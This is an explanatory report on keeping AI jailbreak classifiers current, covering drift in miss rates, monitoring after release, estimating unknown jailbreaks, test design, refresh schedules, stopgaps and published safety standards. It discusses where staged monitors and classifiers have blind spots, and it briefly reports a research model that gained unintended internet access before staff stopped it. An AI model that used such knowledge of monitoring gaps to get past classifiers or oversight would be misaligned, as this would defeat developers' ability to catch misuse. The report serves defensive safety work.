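Anthropic and OpenAI both combine classifiers with checks after the fact. Anthropic lists retrospective analysis of misuse patterns among Fable 5's launch safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses.

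After a model's release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users trying to misuse it, for instance for cyberattacks or biological weapons. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees being able to gather information from several accounts as an advantage of this approach. A classifier that has to decide while the user waits has much less information. But the investigation happens after the model has answered, so it is more useful for stopping long projects than for preventing a single dangerous reply.

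The most detailed figures on OpenAI's monitoring concern research models inside the company, not customers' jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring all customer traffic would be expensive, but monitoring one exchange in 20 would add only about 1% to the total.

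A staged system misses any jailbreak that its first detectors overlook, because the better investigators in later stages never examine it. A developer could measure how often this happens by sending a small random sample of traffic directly to the last stage.

Somebody also has to act on an alert. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of such an alert. If that rule applied here, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The incident involved the model's own behaviour rather than a user's jailbreak, but slow decisions would undermine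 a jailbreak monitor in the same way.

### Reports from outside

The report that led to the Fable 5 repair came from Amazon, not from Anthropic's own monitoring. Outside testers can find jailbreaks the classifier misses because they read the answers themselves instead of relying on the classifier to flag them.

Anthropic takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The round-the-clock team it announced in June should read urgent reports sooner, and severity grading can help staff decide which to handle first. Neither will shorten the time between a jailbreak's first use and its first report, but bounties may, because they give people a reason to search for jailbreaks and report them before anyone uses them for harm.

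Governments also test safeguards. In June, Anthropic promised to let US government partners test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, before release. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. This second commitment gives Anthropic an outside check on whether its fixes work.

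Independent testers can examine the monitoring itself if they have enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. A tester allowed to work inside the company could send known jailbreaks through the service and check whether anyone received an alert. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether the company noticed the jailbreaks.

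The number of reports is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks exist. Reports may fall because the classifier has improved or because fewer people are looking. The overlap between two sources says more. Suppose active monitoring finds 20 working wrappers in a month, outside testers find 15, and six are on both lists. If the two sources find jailbreaks independently, the estimated total is

N ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

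Together the two sources have found 29 jailbreaks, so about 21 would remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. For jailbreaks the estimate is likely to be too low, because popular wrappers are easy for both sources to find and rarely used ones are hard for both. Even so, if the two lists hardly overlap, the developer has good reason to think many more jailbreaks are in use.

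### How many fresh jailbreaks a test needs

A developer can also collect new jailbreaks and run them through the classifier. Suppose it misses a share m of all jailbreaks and the developer tests n unrelated ones. The chance of seeing at least one miss is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the developer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m

| True miss rate | Fresh jailbreaks needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
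|---|---|
| 5.5% | 53 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

The lowest and highest rates in the table are from Piet and colleagues' frozen classifier at the start and end of its nine months. Testing it on about 50 fresh jailbreaks would very probably have revealed a miss at the end, but would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing one at the start.

A single miss is too little data to estimate the miss rate precisely. One miss in 300 tests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 1.8%. A developer needs about 1,500 tests to estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

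These numbers assume that the jailbreaks are unrelated. A classifier tends to catch or miss the same wrapper again and again, so changing only the request inside it adds little information. If each wrapper appears k times, the effective size of the test is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is how strongly the results for one wrapper agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With 300 prompts made from ten wrappers, k is 30. If ρ were 0.5, for illustration, the test would be worth only about 19 unrelated jailbreaks.

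The source of the prompts matters as much as their number. If staff take them from requests the classifier flagged, they will find no misses. If they use only successful bounty reports, every prompt has already beaten some version of the classifier, so the test will probably overstate the miss rate in ordinary traffic. Jailbreaks from forums, or from red-teamers who have not practised against this classifier, give a fairer estimate of drift. Measuring resistance to adaptive attacks requires a separate test in which red-teamers can try repeatedly.

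### Why the test set has to change

A test set gets easier each time a developer adds the jailbreaks the classifier missed to the training data, because the next classifier learns to catch them. The old prompts are still useful for checking that a repair lasts, but they no longer show how many new jailbreaks the classifier misses. To measure that, the developer should count only jailbreaks that appeared after the classifier's training data cutoff.

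Even prompts that never enter the training data become less useful as a test if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of a classifier each miss 1% of jailbreaks, and the developer tests all of them on the same 300 prompts. If their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one version caught all 300. The developer would probably release that version, believing it was better than the others. Real versions share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a final test on unused prompts would avoid it.

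Public prompts also end up in other people's training data, as Young suspected had happened with some public classifiers. A developer who builds a classifier on somebody else's base model often can't know which jailbreaks were in that model's training data, so the safest test prompts are recent or have never been public.

The jailbreaks in circulation change as well. In the data from 2023, a typical small cluster of prompts circulated for 42 days, so a two-month-old test set would have contained many prompts that people had stopped sharing. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks in about 13 months, or roughly 150 every 42 days. Even if those 150 had all been unrelated, testing a classifier on them would have had a 95% chance of revealing a miss only if the classifier missed about 2% or more of jailbreaks. To detect a lower miss rate that quickly, a developer would have needed red-teamers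 to write more jailbreaks.

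## How often to refresh a classifier

A classifier can keep up with drift through regular retraining. But a new technique can get past it at any time, and what matters then is how soon the developer notices and deploys a fix. Nobody seems to have published a way to calculate a refresh interval from either drift or the arrival of new techniques. The two models used here are therefore only illustrations, and they use measured figures where those exist and assumed ones elsewhere.

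### Drift and the regular schedule

Suppose that a new classifier misses a share m of jailbreaks and that drift doubles its miss rate every d months. The developer refreshes it every T months, which brings the miss rate back down to m. The average miss rate between refreshes is then

average = m × (2^(T/d) − 1) / ((T/d) × ln 2)

The classifier that Piet and colleagues froze in 2023 started with a miss rate of 0.2%, which doubled about every 1.9 months if it grew steadily. The last column of the table assumes that the miss rate doubles every three weeks instead.

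| Refresh interval | Average miss rate if d is 1.9 months | Average miss rate if d is three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Monthly | 0.24% | 0.34% |
| Quarterly | 0.36% | 1.3% |
| Six months | 0.72% | 14% |
| Nine months | 1.6% | Over 100%, so the formula no longer applies |

At the 2023 pace, a service that receives 1,000 jailbreaks a day would miss an average of 2.4 a day with monthly refreshes and 2.1 with weekly ones. Switching from monthly to weekly would stop one more jailbreak every three days but would require more than four times as much retraining and testing. Refreshing quarterly instead of every nine months would stop 12 more a day. If misses doubled every three weeks, a quarterly schedule would be much too slow, and a monthly one would let through 50% more jailbreaks than a weekly one.

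How often to refresh a classifier depends on how quickly its miss rate doubles. Refreshing twice per doubling time keeps the average miss rate about 20% above that of a new classifier. Refreshing once per doubling time puts it 44% above, and refreshing once every two doubling times makes it more than twice as high as a new classifier's. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the doubling time for its own traffic. It can get one by keeping an old version of the classifier and testing it each month on newly collected jailbreaks, though this may require several hundred of them.

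The doubling curve fits the 2023 results poorly over long periods, probably because much of the loss came early. A curve that rises fast and then levels off fits better:

miss rate after t months ≈ 0.2% + 5.3% × (1 − e^(−t/2.25))

With this curve, the average miss rate is about 0.5% for weekly refreshes, 1.2% for monthly and 2.6% for quarterly, so frequent refreshes look much more valuable. But the curve is probably too pessimistic for a classifier whose developer keeps adding to the old training data. For a refresh every two months, it predicts a miss rate of 2.0%, while the doubling curve predicts 0.29%. In the interval experiments, a classifier retrained that often on human labels had a miss rate of 0.3% to 0.4%. Those tests allowed more false positives, so this rough comparison favours the doubling curve only tentatively. Monthly refreshes are a reasonable starting point, as long as people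 check the labels.

The best interval also depends on traffic and cost. Suppose a refresh costs as much as the harm from R missed jailbreaks, and the service receives N jailbreaks a month. For intervals shorter than the doubling time, the total cost is lowest at roughly

T ≈ √(2Rd / (N × m × ln 2))

For a service with 30,000 jailbreaks a month and an R of ten, the best interval between refreshes is a little under a month. For a service with 300 jailbreaks a month and the same R, the full formula gives about five months. A small operator can therefore reasonably refresh less often, even though its classifier goes stale just as fast. Nobody knows R precisely, so the formula is more useful for comparing operators than for choosing a date.

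### New techniques and the speed of repair

For new techniques, let k be the number that get past the classifier each year, and D the average number of days the developer takes to notice and repair each one:

exposed days per year ≈ k × D

If six techniques appear each year and each stays usable for 18 days, the periods of exposure total 108 days, compared with 12 if each stays usable for two days. If the techniques arrive at random, at least one is usable about 26% of the time with 18-day repairs and 3% with two-day repairs. The 18-day figure is the shorter estimate for the Fable 5 repair and excludes any use of the jailbreak before Amazon's report.

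The number six is an assumption. New families appear less often than that, but a new variant may need its own repair. Sangfor had to update its classifier for 15 new threats in about three months, a rate of about 60 a year. If each stayed open for 18 days, about three would be open at any given time.

Scheduled retraining does little about this, because the prompts of a technique that nobody has noticed are either missing from the training data or labelled harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 days consist of 14 to notice the technique and four to repair the classifier:

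| Change | Days to notice | Days from noticing to repair | Exposed days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 | 108 |
| Scheduled refreshes four times as often | 14 | 4 | 108 |
| Repairs twice as fast | 14 | 2 | 96 |
| Detection twice as fast | 7 | 4 | 66 |
| One day for each | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Repairs held back for the next monthly refresh | 14 | About 19 | About 200 |

The schedule matters a lot only when a developer waits for set dates to release fixes, which nearly doubles its exposure (last row).

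Fast detection helps even more if a technique spreads after its first use. If use grows steadily from zero, the number of missed jailbreaks rises with the square of the exposure time. Cutting that time from 18 days to two would then prevent about 99% of the misses, compared with 89% if use were constant.

To compare this with drift, suppose that each new technique makes up 6% of all jailbreaks while it is open, and that the classifier misses 90% of the jailbreaks that use it. Over a year, 108 exposed days would add 1.6 percentage points to the average miss rate, and 12 would add 0.18. Refreshing weekly instead of monthly would save only 0.03 points at the 2023 pace. On these assumptions, detecting and repairing faster would prevent more than forty times as many misses as refreshing weekly instead of monthly.

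The length of each exposure matters as well as the total. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumes that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that stops working after two days would interrupt such a project early, and the novice would need another one to continue. Anthropic admits that somebody might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without the model, in which case even two days could be too long.

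The same report describes several ways to notice jailbreaks sooner. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past traffic, where no user is waiting for an answer. It hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When the report was written, it also paid $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. It planned to run the offline classifiers on the bug bounty's traffic too. Participants report their successes, so the company could check how many its monitoring would have found without their reports.

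### A combined policy

A large service could start with a monthly refresh, using recent jailbreaks and recent harmless requests with checked labels. The schedule should commit the developer to building and testing a new version, but not to releasing it. If the new version does no better than the old one, the developer can wait another month before replacing it. A month without a release still has some value, because staff practise the steps they will need in an emergency.

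Some events should start a refresh, or at least a test, without waiting for the date:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a universal jailbreak on a high-harm subject | Stopgap the same day, then an immediate refresh |
| The same working wrapper appears on unrelated accounts or a public forum | Unscheduled refresh |
| The miss rate on fresh jailbreaks is well above the rate at release | Bring the next refresh forward |
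| False positives rise above the agreed budget | Reset the threshold, then retrain with more harmless examples |
| The main model changes | Full retest before release |

The limit for the miss rate should be high enough that the measured rate seldom exceeds it by chance, so the right limit depends on how many fresh jailbreaks the developer tests.

Anthropic decides how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, and with what, by considering how widely known and universal it is, how good the answers it produces are, what resources a fix would take, and how much the fix would affect legitimate users. A widely known jailbreak that produces detailed weapons advice would justify a crude block within hours, while an unreliable one reported privately could wait for a more precise fix.

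While a new classifier trains, the developer can block the jailbreak's known wording with text-matching rules, suspend the accounts involved, send requests on the affected subject to a weaker model, or switch off a feature that the jailbreak needs. Lowering the blocking threshold is also quick, but it does little against an unfamiliar technique that scores no higher than ordinary traffic. Each of these stopgaps should have an expiry date, because a hastily written rule may otherwise keep blocking legitimate users for months after the new classifier is in place.

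Changing the main model calls for a full retest, even if the classifier stays the same. The new model may read encodings that the old one couldn't, it may be less robust, as Fable 5.1 was, and it will usually need a new linear probe. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards one at a time and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, and a combined test can reveal gaps that appear only when they interact.

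Part of this testing takes little enough human work to repeat at every refresh. Timm and colleagues use 60,000 automatically scored prompts per model in the first stage of their tests. A developer could run something similar each month and save its human red-teamers for new models and major changes to the classifier. Timm and colleagues also recommend turning every jailbreak that red-teamers find into a reusable template, so that later tests cover its variants as well as the original prompt.

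### Adjusting the policy to the harm and the operator

The right speed depends on what a missed jailbreak could lead to, and on how many people the operator can assign to the problem. These targets are judgements based on the two models, not an industry standard:

| Operator | Scheduled refresh | Stopgap after confirming a jailbreak | Proper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, for weapons and serious cyberattacks | Monthly, or more often if drift is fast | Within hours | Within days |
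| Large developer, for less serious misuse | Monthly to quarterly | Within days | By the next refresh |
| Small operator with its own classifier | Quarterly | Within a day or two | Within two weeks |
| Operator that buys a classifier | When the supplier updates it | The same day, with its own rules | Depends on the supplier |

A large developer may want separate classifiers for the first two rows. It can then repair the weapons classifier quickly, and accept extra false positives on that subject, without affecting how other subjects are handled. The drawback is having more classifiers to test and maintain.

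For a small operator, detecting new jailbreaks is probably a better use of money than frequent retraining. Someone who spends an hour a week reading forums and answers emailed reports could considerably shorten the time it takes to notice a new technique. A quarterly refresh is acceptable only if misses double about as slowly as they did in 2023. If the operator finds them doubling every three weeks, it should switch to monthly refreshes or buy a classifier from a supplier that can keep up.

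An operator that buys a classifier and can't retrain it can still set the threshold using its own traffic, add text-matching rules, limit how many requests an account may send, suspend accounts, and run a second supplier's classifier alongside the first. It can also collect fresh jailbreaks each month and test whether the classifier still catches them. If the miss rate keeps rising and the supplier doesn't update the classifier, the operator can only refresh it by replacing the product.

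For a purchased classifier, the contract matters more than the refresh schedule. It should state how quickly the supplier responds to reports, how it announces new versions, and whether the operator can return to an old version if a new one blocks too many legitimate requests. The operator adds further delay if it doesn't install updates immediately. If a supplier takes 18 days to notice and repair a jailbreak and the operator installs updates once a month, the average exposure grows to about 33 days. If a downloadable classifier's publisher no longer updates it, the exposure continues indefinitely.

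*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require FAR.AI's standard when they buy AI systems. A private customer could require it too, but would also need to ask when the supplier last ran the tests.

### What published standards require

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks it covers should reliably get detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks from a model. The standard sets no timetable for updates, but because people keep discovering new versions, a model could meet it in July and fail it in December even if neither the model nor its classifier changes. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release and to revise the standard periodically. Neither the standard nor the leaderboard covers adaptive attacks yet.

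The EU has more detailed rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that AI companies can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. They must also review their whole risk framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think their safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective.

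For their most capable models, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved one. The first exception suits classifiers poorly because a classifier can go stale while the model stays the same. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring signatories to update the report whenever something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must list in advance the conditions that would do so. A developer could list a maximum miss rate, which would make its refresh trigger a commitment to a regulator.

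The code also requires companies to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective. This is the closest it comes to requiring an estimate of drift. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so a company could hardly repeat the whole process at each monthly refresh. But it allows lighter, automated tests at points the company chooses, including at set times.

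Under the European Commission document, a company's disclosure procedure can't delay publication of independent evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days after the company learns of them, unless there are exceptional reasons, such as a material increase in risk. The company doesn't have to fix anything in that time, but a developer that knows a jailbreak will become public in about six weeks has a strong reason to repair its classifier first.

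Companies' own frameworks mostly follow the same pattern of yearly reviews and reassessment when a model becomes more capable. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a looser condition than the EU's. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. These rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

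Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists finding and patching jailbreaks among its possible safeguards, and allows safeguards to be changed after release if monitoring shows this is needed. Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Under that rule alone, Google would not reassess a version that is easier to jailbreak but no more capable.

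In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises certain protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with continual red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. How often the classifiers would need refreshing depends on how their robustness is tested. An old classifier might pass the original test indefinitely, because neither the classifier nor the test changes, but regular refreshes would be needed if the test used current jailbreaks.

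The evaluation group METR has written sample rules that developers can adapt to the EU code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for lighter tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. Before releasing a model that could substantially help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, the developer would have to show that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak. That release standard is demanding, but all of these tests depend on changes to the model, so a jailbreak that appears on a forum six months after release wouldn't trigger any of them. The developer would have to rely on the draft's provisions for monitoring after release.

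No large developer seems to have published a regular interval for refreshing its classifiers. Anthropic's estimate of one to ten days is for repairs, and the company doesn't say how often it retrains when nobody has reported a problem. Sangfor's record gives a better idea of the pace in practice. Sangfor recorded a new threat about once every six days, and it retrained its classifier after staff had confirmed one, not on fixed dates.
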